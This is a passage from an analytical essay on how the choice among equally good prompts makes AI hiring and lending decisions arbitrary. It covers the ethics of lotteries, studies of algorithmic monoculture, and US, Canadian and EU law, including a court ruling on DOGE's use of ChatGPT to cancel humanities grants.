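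Competition has no effect on a private firm's choice between two equally good prompts, because neither puts the firm at a disadvantage. It might drive out firms that use arbitrary methods if their competitors have better ones.

### Breaking a tie

The insurer has one interview left, and nothing it knows favours either Joan or Hannah. It could settle the matter in several ways.

| Method | Chances once the insurer has fixed the method | Could a recruiter steer the result? | Would Joan know the method? |
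|---|---|---|---|
| Announced lottery | One half each | Not if others can check the draw | Yes |
| Unannounced choice of prompt | One is certain to win | Only by guessing whom the wording favours | No |
| Alphabetical order | Hannah is certain to win | Yes, by adopting the rule after seeing the names | Only if the insurer says so |
| Prompt chosen after seeing whom it selects | The recruiter's favourite is certain to win | Yes | No |

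Philosophers disagree about why the lottery is fair. Broome (1984) argues in *Selecting people randomly* that people with equal claims to a scarce good should have those claims satisfied equally. When only one person can have the good, on his view, a lottery that gives each an equal chance is the nearest substitute. Some unfairness remains because someone still gets nothing.

The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* calls this the sanitizing effect. For example, someone who chooses by coin toss can't favour a friend's daughter. A lottery also keeps out good reasons, so it is appropriate only when the bad reasons it blocks matter more. Stone rejects the idea that a chance is a kind of compensation. If it were, the people who miss out on a kidney should get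 a larger share of chances than the person who receives it, which is impossible. Broome's defenders could reply that the chance is meant to treat people equally beforehand, not to make up for losing.

If the recruiter wrote the unannounced prompt before seeing any applications, Stone's concern is mostly met, because the recruiter could hardly have been favouring Hannah. But a recruiter who once worked in a call centre may still put customer experience first out of sympathy for people with a similar history. On Broome's view, there is also the problem that Joan never had an equal chance, because her result was settled once the insurer fixed the prompt.

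Kulynych and colleagues distinguish a random decision from a decision made with a model whose training includes random noise. Suppose several equally qualified people apply for a job. Choosing at random treats them alike, while choosing by alphabetical order does not and may keep excluding the same people. Training with random noise still produces one fixed model, which the employer then uses for everybody. The decision about a particular person involves no randomness, so Kulynych and colleagues compare such a model to alphabetical order.

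The same is true of a prompt that a recruiter picked for no reason, at least if the model gives the same answer each time. Even a proper lottery involves some picking, as Elster notes, because somebody has to decide whether heads means Joan or Hannah. That is harmless because the coin is tossed afterwards. Nothing random follows the picking of a fixed prompt, so if Joan applies again next year with the same CV, she will fail again.

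Run-to-run variation adds chance at the moment of decision, but it makes a poor lottery because the odds are unknown and may differ between equally good applicants. A stronger applicant can lose to a weaker one, and a recruiter who dislikes the result can quietly run the application again.

Alphabetical order has one advantage over the unannounced prompt: the insurer can state it in a sentence and people can object to it. They would have good grounds, because surnames are related to ethnic background and the same people would lose every time. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues for a constructed lottery over a "natural" one when there is reason to suspect the natural one is biased. The argument also applies to prompts, since nobody knows in advance which kinds of people a particular order of criteria will favour.

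Choosing the prompt after seeing whom it selects is the one clear wrong among the four. Suppose the recruiter tries both orders and keeps the one that selects Hannah, whose mother is a friend. A recruiter with no such motive could have used the same prompt and got the same result. The account of fairness in Stone's (2009) *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* explains the difference. One of its conditions, fairness of treatment, is found only in the intentions of the person who allocates the good, not in who receives it. Nobody could detect this kind of favouritism by inspecting the prompt. An insurer can guard against it by recording when it adopted each prompt and what it knew at the time.

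Comparing prompts on past applications is different, because it gives the recruiter a reason, independent of who is applying now, to prefer one prompt.

### People are inconsistent too

The insurer might reply that its recruiters were never consistent either. Two of them might well have disagreed about Joan's application if one had read it before lunch and the other after. It would be strange to object to inconsistency in prompt-based decisions when people are even less consistent.

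US asylum decisions show how inconsistent people can be. In *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, TRAC, a research centre that analyses immigration court records, found a median gap of 56.8 percentage points between the denial rates of the strictest and most lenient judges on the same court. This probably exaggerates the effect of the judge, because it compares only the extremes and because judges may see different kinds of cases, with different denial rates. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports that judges denied asylum to 93% of Guatemalans whose best language was Kekchi, but only 57% of those whose best language was Mam.

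The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2017), which audits the federal government for Congress, provides better evidence. It analysed 595,795 applications heard at 28 of the 58 immigration courts between 1995 and 2014, and found differences between courts and between judges even after controlling for factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependents. For a representative applicant with the same average characteristics, GAO estimated that the success rate from May 2007 to fiscal year 2014 would vary by 29 percentage points in affirmative cases, which people bring on their own initiative, and by 38 points in defensive cases, which they bring to avoid removal. Statistical controls can't capture every difference between cases, but the remaining differences are unlikely to account fully for gaps this large.

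If two decision-makers heard the same cases and one approved 38 percentage points more of the applicants than the other, they would disagree about at least 38% of them. Switching between two good prompts probably changes a strong model's yes-or-no answer for only a few percent of people. The comparison is rough, because asylum cases are unusually hard and the insurer's recruiters may be much more consistent than immigration judges. Still, an organisation that replaces inconsistent people with a well-tested prompt could make its decisions considerably less arbitrary.

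That is a good argument for using the prompt, but it doesn't excuse the arbitrariness that remains. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also questions the comparison with a single human. Employers and lenders seldom leave important decisions to one person's discretion. They have written procedures, several people with defined roles, and ways for applicants to challenge mistakes. The chapter cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that such systems require reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error. Organisations that adopted these protections because people are unreliable can't use that unreliability to justify dropping them when a model makes the decisions.

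A consistent model also does not guarantee consistent decisions when a person has the final say. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* points out that critics of arbitrary algorithms had mostly not tested whether differences between models lead to different decisions by the people who use them.

Inconsistent humans are fairer than a fixed prompt in one respect. When a court assigns judges at random, every asylum seeker has some chance of getting a lenient one, but an applicant whom the insurer's prompt ranks just below the cut-off has no such chance.

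Human inconsistency is also much harder to measure than inconsistency between prompts. A court can't easily have ten judges decide the same 500 cases, so GAO had to rely on statistical controls. The insurer can easily rerun past applications with other prompts, so it has far less excuse for not knowing how many people are in Joan's position.

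## When many organisations rely on similar systems

One insurer may not have wronged Joan by rejecting her. But suppose she applies for similar posts at nine more insurers, and all of them rent their screening software from the first insurer's supplier. The supplier has written one prompt for all its customers, with customer experience last in the list of criteria. The model scores her CV 64 every time, and all ten insurers reject her. This is systemic exclusion, in which many decision-makers reject the same person because they rely on the same or similar systems.

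Organisations often share systems because, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out, few have the resources to build their own. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one company, HireVue. Researchers call this reliance on shared systems algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop.

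### Why scale changes the argument

Creel and Hellman think that an isolated arbitrary decision generally wrongs nobody, but they are concerned about arbitrary decisions made at scale. A borrower refused by one lender can usually try another, unless the others use the same tool. Being shut out of most jobs or most credit is a serious harm on many moral theories, because it can stop people from developing their abilities, limit their choices about how to live, or leave them among the worst off. Creel and Hellman argue that a harm this large needs a justification. A lender with an arbitrary tool can't justify the harm by saying that the tool serves its aims well. Even when a tool does serve those aims, that reason may be too weak if the harm is great enough.

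In one of their examples, the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data all happen to have been terrible employees, so the model learns to reject anyone who went there. Those graduates can work elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but if every employer uses it, they can't, and no employer gains anything by excluding them.

The supplier's prompt is harder to criticise, because its criteria are sensible and nobody knows of a better order for them. It serves each insurer well, but that doesn't justify all ten using the same prompt. If five of them had put customer experience first, they would have expected equally good trainees, and Joan would have had five interviews. The insurers therefore need another justification for uniformity, such as the cost of testing and maintaining several prompts, and that cost is probably small.

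Creel has since based the objection on what people could reasonably reject, an argument that *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises. On this view, people who are shut out can reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of just moving it to somebody else. Whether varied prompts would do that depends on how much the resulting decisions differ and on whether the number of places is fixed.

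### How much varied prompts can help

Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they share one decision, that probability is 30%.

| | One shared decision | Ten independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reject the applicant | 30% | 0.0006% |
| All ten accept the applicant | 70% | 2.8% |
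| Some accept and some reject | 0% | 97.2% |
| Two given employers disagree | 0% | 42% |

Independence nearly eliminates systemic exclusion, but almost everyone's result then depends on which employer they applied to. That is a serious drawback if the employers all want the same kind of person. In that case, the rate at which two yes-or-no screens disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so 42% disagreement would require the screens to be wrong about at least 21% of applicants on average. Employers with different needs can disagree more without making mistakes.

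Equally defensible prompts for one good model would probably disagree much less. Suppose 27% of applicants fail under every prompt, 67% pass under every prompt, and the other 6% have an even chance with each. If ten employers share one prompt, all ten reject the same 30% of applicants. If each uses a different prompt, barely more than 27% are rejected by all ten. Varying the prompts therefore lets almost everyone whose rejection depended on the prompt pass with at least one employer, but it doesn't help the 27% who fail under every prompt.

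This helps the right people, those with a complaint about arbitrariness, but it doesn't make any single decision less arbitrary. Joan would get interviews at some insurers and not at others, and none of them could explain the difference by her merits. To reduce exclusion further, the supplier would need prompts that give different results for more people, so more results would depend on which prompt an employer used. An applicant who can apply to only one local employer would face this added arbitrariness without getting a second chance elsewhere.

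Every reasonable system may also reject some of the same people for bad reasons. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Allocation Multiplicity* that equally good models can all treat some qualified people as risky. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that many different good models are possible in theory, but standard training often fails to produce that diversity unless developers aim for it. Likewise, a supplier that writes ten versions of a prompt without checking how their results differ could end up with ten that reject the same people.

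### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that using varied systems doesn't increase the number of jobs. If firms share a ranking and hire in turn, the first takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and so on until the posts are full. A candidate rejected by one firm can therefore still be hired by another. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, a given candidate has a one in three chance of being left without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. This happens in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings.

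The comparison between 30% and 6 in a million depends on every employer keeping a fixed pass mark, so that more people pass somewhere when the prompts vary. The extra people may get interviews, but if there are still only 100 posts, each one who is hired displaces somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can provide practice and confidence, but doubt that it is worth much if it doesn't lead to a job.

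This is a strong objection to counting rejections at the screening stage as lost jobs. It is weaker for credit, because the number of loans isn't fixed in the way the number of jobs is. If every lender uses the same prompt and refuses a reliable borrower, the money doesn't have to go to another borrower, and she may go without a loan. Varied prompts would give more people loans, though some of them would default.

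Another concern is that a shared system may reject the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so a shared ranking will change. They also show that separate systems can keep excluding the same person. Suppose two firms each hire their top candidate, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. Neither firm hires B, even if both later reverse their rankings. Joan could improve her score, but another insurer with an equally good prompt would already have interviewed her.

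Discrimination may be easier to find and correct when organisations share a system, because one ranking determines the results. If they use ten different prompts, an auditor has to examine ten systems and how they interact.

### Rejection by a real supplier's models

Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Its models compare each applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff. From December 2018 to December 2022, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average. The researchers treat these as rejections because a recruiter is unlikely to consider them further.

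Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. If rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate, roughly 0.02% would have. Most of this overlap arose across different models from one supplier, pymetrics, since very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a bad session could count against someone in many applications.

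The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but real applicants apply for far fewer jobs. When the researchers limited the analysis to positions linked by shared applicants to those a person had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

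These were not language models. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs.

### Simulations with language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. In one test, up to 20 firms recruited for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

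Using different models therefore removed most, but far from all, of the exclusion. Choosing models from a single company, or the latest model from each of five companies, excluded slightly more people than choosing at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of using one model everywhere. Some of the remaining 20% were probably a poor fit for the job. The test varied the model, and varying only the prompt would probably leave more people without an interview.

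Kim and colleagues then gave each of the 30 firms a single post, so half of the 60 applicants would not get a job however the firms ranked them. Applicants who found work now did better when all the firms used the same model, because the people it ranked highly got several offers and could choose among them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. With one, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent a single application, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. But among the markets in which firms used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

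In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. According to the page for their code, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, they gave the models no worked examples and kept those whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. They found that the models were similar, but that people were rarely shut out by the whole set and left without recourse. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

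This is the most direct evidence that varied prompts could reduce systemic exclusion, though "some diversity" leaves open how many people would benefit. Adding systems can only make it rarer for someone to be excluded by all of them, so a result for a large set of models is reassuring mainly to people who can apply to many organisations. Five points is a generous tolerance, and an employer with good evidence that two systems differed by that much could not call them equally good. A stricter tolerance would leave fewer models to choose from, and they would probably disagree less.

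Kim and colleagues cite less encouraging work on tasks such as writing code, where changing the prompt did not fix the lack of variety in a model's output. Changing the prompt may have more effect on yes-or-no decisions, because a small change in score can move a borderline applicant across the cut-off.

### How similar would independent decisions be?

All these studies rely on an assumption about how often decisions would agree if the systems were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that there is no neutral way to choose this baseline, and that the choice can determine whether the results show monoculture.

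The 6-in-a-million figure shows the problem. It assumes that every applicant has the same 30% chance of rejection. Suppose instead that a quarter of applicants are weak and each employer rejects them 90% of the time, while the rest are strong and each employer rejects them 10% of the time. The average rejection rate is still 30%, and the ten employers still decide independently. But the share of applicants rejected by all ten is now

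0.25 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.75 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 8.7%

That is nearly 15,000 times the original figure, without any shared system. An auditor who used the simpler baseline would blame monoculture for agreement that came from real differences between applicants.

Jo and colleagues found a similar effect in the exam questions that Kim and colleagues had used to measure correlated errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. But models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

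A lack of correlation after adjusting for question difficulty doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, any question those models all got wrong counted as hard, so the models seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. Similarly, if every employer used the same prompt, an auditor who judged applicants by their rejections would conclude that an applicant they all rejected was a weak candidate, even if the prompt was the reason.

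Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds, including a diverse set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines. In one of the two datasets, they found that models seemed to cluster by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, so some monoculture was probably real.

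The same doubt applies to the pymetrics result. Bommasani and colleagues support their baseline with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections were about as independent as the baseline predicts, but the researchers had made the applications equally appealing, so employers had few differences in merit to agree about. Real applicants differ more, and even independent recruiters would reject some of them repeatedly. Although 4% of the pymetrics applicants failed everywhere, it is uncertain how much of that was due to monoculture.

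### Does instability fall more heavily on some groups?

Groups with the same selection rate can differ in how much their members' results depend on the prompt. Suppose a system selects 40 people from each of two groups of 100, whichever prompt it uses. In the first group, it always selects the same 40. In the second, it always selects the same 30, but the other ten vary with the prompt and come from a set of 20 borderline people. Comparing selection rates would not reveal that one in five people in the second group has a result that depends on the prompt.

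*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites three studies which found that some demographic groups bear more of the arbitrariness than others. This is a reason to check whether the same is true of prompts, but the studies concern the choice between trained models and their findings may not carry over. A group can also look less stable only because more of its members are selected. If prompts chose people at random, two prompts would disagree about 50% of a group with a 50% selection rate, but only 18% of a group with a 10% rate. An auditor should therefore compare people with similar chances of success, and should record whether a change of prompt mostly helps or hurts them.

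How often a group succeeds is also a separate question from how stable its results are. Across all the pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths level below which American regulators usually become concerned. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. This is good evidence that a supplier's overall average can hide disparities at particular employers. It doesn't show whether Black applicants' results would change more often than white applicants' under another equally good model or prompt.

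Anyone could use the decisions that Morla and colleagues released to test whether changing the prompt alters more outcomes for applicants whose names suggest one group than for those whose names suggest another. However, real applicants might differ in ways that a change of name does not capture.

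## When the law treats a decision as arbitrary

The law's protection of Joan depends first on who rejected her. American law requires government agencies to have adequate reasons for many of their decisions and lets courts review those reasons. Private insurers mostly do not need such reasons, but they have specific duties, most importantly not to discriminate. Legislators and judges developed most of these rules before language models existed, and courts have only begun to apply them to prompts.

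### What American agencies have to justify

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how US federal agencies act, allows courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about car safety rules, usually called *State Farm*, the Supreme Court explained that an agency has to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation of what it did, and that it fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) explains that a court judges an agency by the reasons the agency had at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

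A decision can pass the test without being the best possible one. Suppose an agency awards training grants with a prompt that lists four criteria. It tried the criteria in two orders on past applications, found no evidence that either was better, and fixed one before applications opened. An applicant who lost only because of the order would probably lose in court, since the agency looked at the evidence and can explain why it had to choose an order. The agency would be in a much weaker position if it had never tested the prompt, or if it had edited the prompt halfway through and couldn't explain why two identical applications got different results. This kind of review is mainly about how the agency chose its prompt, so it isn't enough to show that another prompt would have given a different outcome.

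The agency also has to keep the prompt and the model's answers. In the lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants, which McMahon decided, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned an AI tool. The court ruled in December 2025 that it could not review the decision without the material that had shaped it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that officials had used ChatGPT.

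The Fifth Amendment separately forbids the federal government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process. A person who receives a disability benefit usually has a property interest in keeping it, but hoping for a government job usually doesn't create one. To decide what procedure the government owes, courts follow the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost.

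Prompt multiplicity is evidence about the risk of a mistake. If two prompts give different answers on whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit in 6% of cases, their average error rate must be at least 3%. A claimant's lawyer could use that figure to argue for a better safeguard without knowing which prompt was right. Due process also covers notice and the chance to respond, which people need to contest a decision.

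Equal protection, which courts also read into the Fifth Amendment, limits how the government may sort people. Classifications by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Classifications by sex must be substantially related to an important purpose. Most others need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and either order of four sensible criteria would easily pass that test. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court held that public employees can't bring an equal protection claim just because their employer singled them out for no good reason. It reasoned that discretionary decisions inevitably treat some similar people differently.

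Equal protection therefore offers little help to a person whose result happened to depend on the prompt. It matters when the government uses a prompt to sort cases by race or another protected characteristic, which it can do even if the prompt doesn't mention that characteristic.

### A prompt in court

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH* that the cancellations were unlawful.

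In January 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection with DEI and other disfavoured subjects. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created to cut spending, then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI among the grants that staff had rated as having none.

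Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Almost anything about history, culture or identity can relate "at all" to DEI. ChatGPT classified three projects as related: restoring the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, a museum of fine metalwork, and digitising old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also classified a series of discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans as related, but not a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature. Its explanation for excluding the West Texas project was that it focused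 on veterans. McMahon concluded that the real difference between the two was race.

The government cancelled 1,057 grants because it had labelled them DEI-related. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters and sent them under McDonald's name.

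The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government couldn't point to any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government’s chosen instrument" and held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, those classifications are its own for constitutional purposes.

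This holding should prevent an agency from blaming the model when a result depends on the wording of the agency's prompt. However, other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and the holding concerns constitutional limits that don't apply to private firms.

### Which grounds the judge decided

McMahon gave three grounds for the ruling. First, DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given that power to the NEH's chairperson. Second, the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials had penalised some grants for views they associated with DEI and others for their association with the Biden administration. Third, the cancellations violated equal protection, because officials had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose which grants to cancel.

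McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the APA, because the other grounds led to the same remedy. Two Supreme Court orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether a court like McMahon's can hear APA claims about cancelled grants. Those claims may belong instead in the court that handles contract disputes with the government.

Public accounts differ on this point. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* lists the three grounds correctly, and SDNY Blog, which covers the court, likewise describes a ruling based on the Constitution and a lack of authority. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced that the judge had granted the motion for summary judgment "on all counts". This is easy to misread as including the APA claims, but the plaintiffs had not sought relief under the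 APA in that motion. McMahon's 2025 decision temporarily blocking the cancellations may have added to the confusion, because McMahon thought then that an APA claim was likely to succeed, though only so far as it rested on the constitutional violation.

McMahon came closest to finding the classifications arbitrary when discussing equal protection. The government said it wanted to reward merit and cut waste. Even under the most lenient test, McMahon found the link between those aims and the classifications "so attenuated as to render the distinction arbitrary or irrational", a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court case.

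The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported at the time that it was unclear whether an appeal was planned.

The case does not settle what happens when an agency with proper authority and lawful criteria has two equally good, well-tested prompts. McMahon had no need to answer that question. Fox's prompt was a bad one that left its key term undefined and relied on very short descriptions, and nobody seriously checked the answers. Even an excellent prompt for detecting DEI would not have made the cancellations lawful, because DOGE had no authority and the criterion was unconstitutional. For the same reason, the grant holders didn't have to show that ChatGPT had mislabelled their projects or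 that their grants would have survived under another prompt.

### Private employers and lenders

The constitutional rules described above bind governments, and the APA covers only federal agencies. Private firms have no general duty to avoid arbitrary decisions. An American employer can usually reject an applicant for a poor reason or for none, as long as the law doesn't forbid the reason. This fits Creel and Hellman's view that organisations have no duty to applicants to pursue their own aims well. A practical argument for the rule is that if rejected applicants could sue over the quality of the selection method, judges would have to decide which method picks the best claims handlers, and they know less about that than insurers do.

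Specific duties limit this freedom. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (for people 40 and over) or disability, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes similar limits on lenders. Some of these laws can apply even when nobody intended to discriminate, so it can matter whether a less discriminatory prompt exists. Lenders must also give reasons for refusing credit. If a firm promises to assess everyone in the same way, contract or consumer protection law may require it to do so.

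British law would treat Joan in much the same way. The Equality Act 2010 protects her from discrimination based on certain listed characteristics, and a lack of mathematical training is not one of them. Data protection law gives her some rights over automated decisions, mostly to learn about and challenge them. If both orders of the criteria treat the protected groups alike, discrimination law doesn't give her a right to the order that would have got her an interview.

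Using an untested prompt could therefore be unlawful for a public agency but lawful for a private employer, even if both reject the same people for the same kind of job.

### Unequal arbitrariness in Canadian employment law

Discrimination law might still apply if the choice of model or prompt affects one group's results more than another's. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* argues that it does apply in Canada. Under the Moore test, named after a 2012 Supreme Court case, a complainant must show that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact. The employer can then try to justify what it did.

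In the paper's hypothetical example, an employer in Ontario chooses between two hiring models that are equally accurate and equally fair between groups. The models recommend the same applicants from the majority but different applicants from an ethnic minority. The employer knows this and picks one anyway. A rejected minority applicant takes the employer to court.

The first step is easy, because race is a protected characteristic. The second is the hardest, because the minority as a whole does no worse under either model. The paper argues that unpredictability is itself a burden. Minority applicants are less able than majority applicants to work out what the model rewards, improve their chances and judge how many jobs to apply for, because more of their results depend on which model the employer happened to pick. In a 1989 case, the Supreme Court defined discrimination broadly enough to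 include burdens that a practice unintentionally imposes on only one group.

For the third step, the paper relies on an experiment with survey data on 2,779 applications to Canadian companies. The researchers trained sets of 20 models, varying the data fields, the training settings and the random starting point. The models disagreed more about women than about men. The experiment shows that such a disparity can exist. But the imagined case is about ethnicity, so a real complainant would need evidence about her own group and the employer's system.

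A more serious objection is that nobody experiences a disagreement between the model in use and one the employer never adopted. Once the employer has chosen a model, any applicant who reapplies with the same CV will get the same result, whether they belong to a minority or the majority. Majority applicants also can't plan around a stable model if nobody tells them what it rewards. The argument is much stronger when the system keeps changing, because people then experience the instability. It may therefore apply better to prompts than to trained models, since a recruiter can edit a prompt in a minute.

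A complainant who passed all three steps could still lose if the employer justified the discriminatory standard. In Canada, the employer would have to show that the standard is reasonably necessary for a legitimate purpose connected with the job. That would be hard to show for one prompt if another worked equally well and affected the two groups more evenly.

The paper also considers a sector where most employers use one model. If the model excludes members of a protected group, the harm is greater because they have fewer places left to apply. But the harm may be harder to prove, because employers adapt a shared model to their own needs, and a bias in one firm's version might be absent from another's. The same would be true of ten insurers that rent one language model and each write their own prompt.

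A model could also shut the same people out of a whole sector without disadvantaging any protected group. The paper treats this as a possible gap in discrimination law and suggests that competition law might help. Creel and Hellman think exclusion on that scale needs a justification, but a complainant under the Moore test would have no protected characteristic to point to.

### Accuracy for individuals under the EU AI Act

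If Joan had applied to an insurer in France, the European Union's AI Act could also cover the decision. The Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment and access to essential services. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system. The deployer, which uses it, has fewer.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity conflicts with these duties. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. When the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to work out the details, it said that accuracy means the system's ability to perform its task, and that the share of correct answers is only one possible measure. Two other provisions suggest that accuracy for specific persons matters. Providers' technical documentation for regulators must cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" on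 whom they intend the system to be used, and the instructions for deployers must describe performance for specific persons "when appropriate".

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that high average accuracy is little evidence that a system is reliable for a particular applicant. If half of a set of similarly accurate models would accept her and half would reject her, a provider can't honestly call the system reliable in her case, even if it is right about 90% of people overall. A provider can measure this disagreement without knowing the correct decision. They therefore recommend that providers give deployers a tool that calculates a conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority, for every person the system assesses. The deployer could then decide whether to rely on the system for that person.

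The wording of the Act weakens this argument. Both provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but the paper's quotations omit the last four words. A provider could argue that reporting accuracy separately for men and women, or for younger and older applicants, is enough. The phrase "when appropriate" is also open to dispute. The Act doesn't specify which individuals a provider should assess, and a provider that sells its system to others won't know who will apply. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and accept that their proposal goes beyond what the Act now requires of deployers.

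A provider could also object that a low conflict ratio doesn't show that a decision is correct, and that the ratio depends on which models count as similarly accurate. Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best in their experiments. When predicting whether people had jobs, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, so one that was right 68% of the time would qualify. If only the weaker models disagree about a person, that person has little reason to complain that the choice of the best model was arbitrary.

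The conflict ratio looks like a sensible way for a provider to report how reliable its system is for individuals, but the Act probably doesn't require it. Technical standards could change that in practice, because the Act presumes that providers who follow the official standards comply with it. Those standards were due in 2025, but the standards bodies fell behind schedule.

As originally passed, the Act applied most of its high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and the rest from 2 August 2027. Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed changing these dates in the Digital Omnibus on AI, so a firm needs to check the amended text before relying on either one.

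Frohnapfel and colleagues write about models that a provider can retrain many times. An insurer that rents a language model can't retrain it, but it can cheaply run each application through ten prompts. It may also have more duties than it expects. A deployer that substantially modifies a system takes over the provider's responsibilities, and an insurer that writes its own prompt to turn a general-purpose chatbot into a hiring screen may well count as the provider of that screen. The insurer, not the company that trained the model, would then have to document how accurate the screen is and for whom.

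## What a person needs in order to contest the decision

The law seldom entitles Joan to the prompt that would have got her an interview, so her best hope is usually to persuade the insurer to reconsider. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn the basis of a decision, challenge it and have it reconsidered. To contest her score, Joan has to know that a model was involved, learn the reasons for the score, show that something went wrong, and get a new decision.

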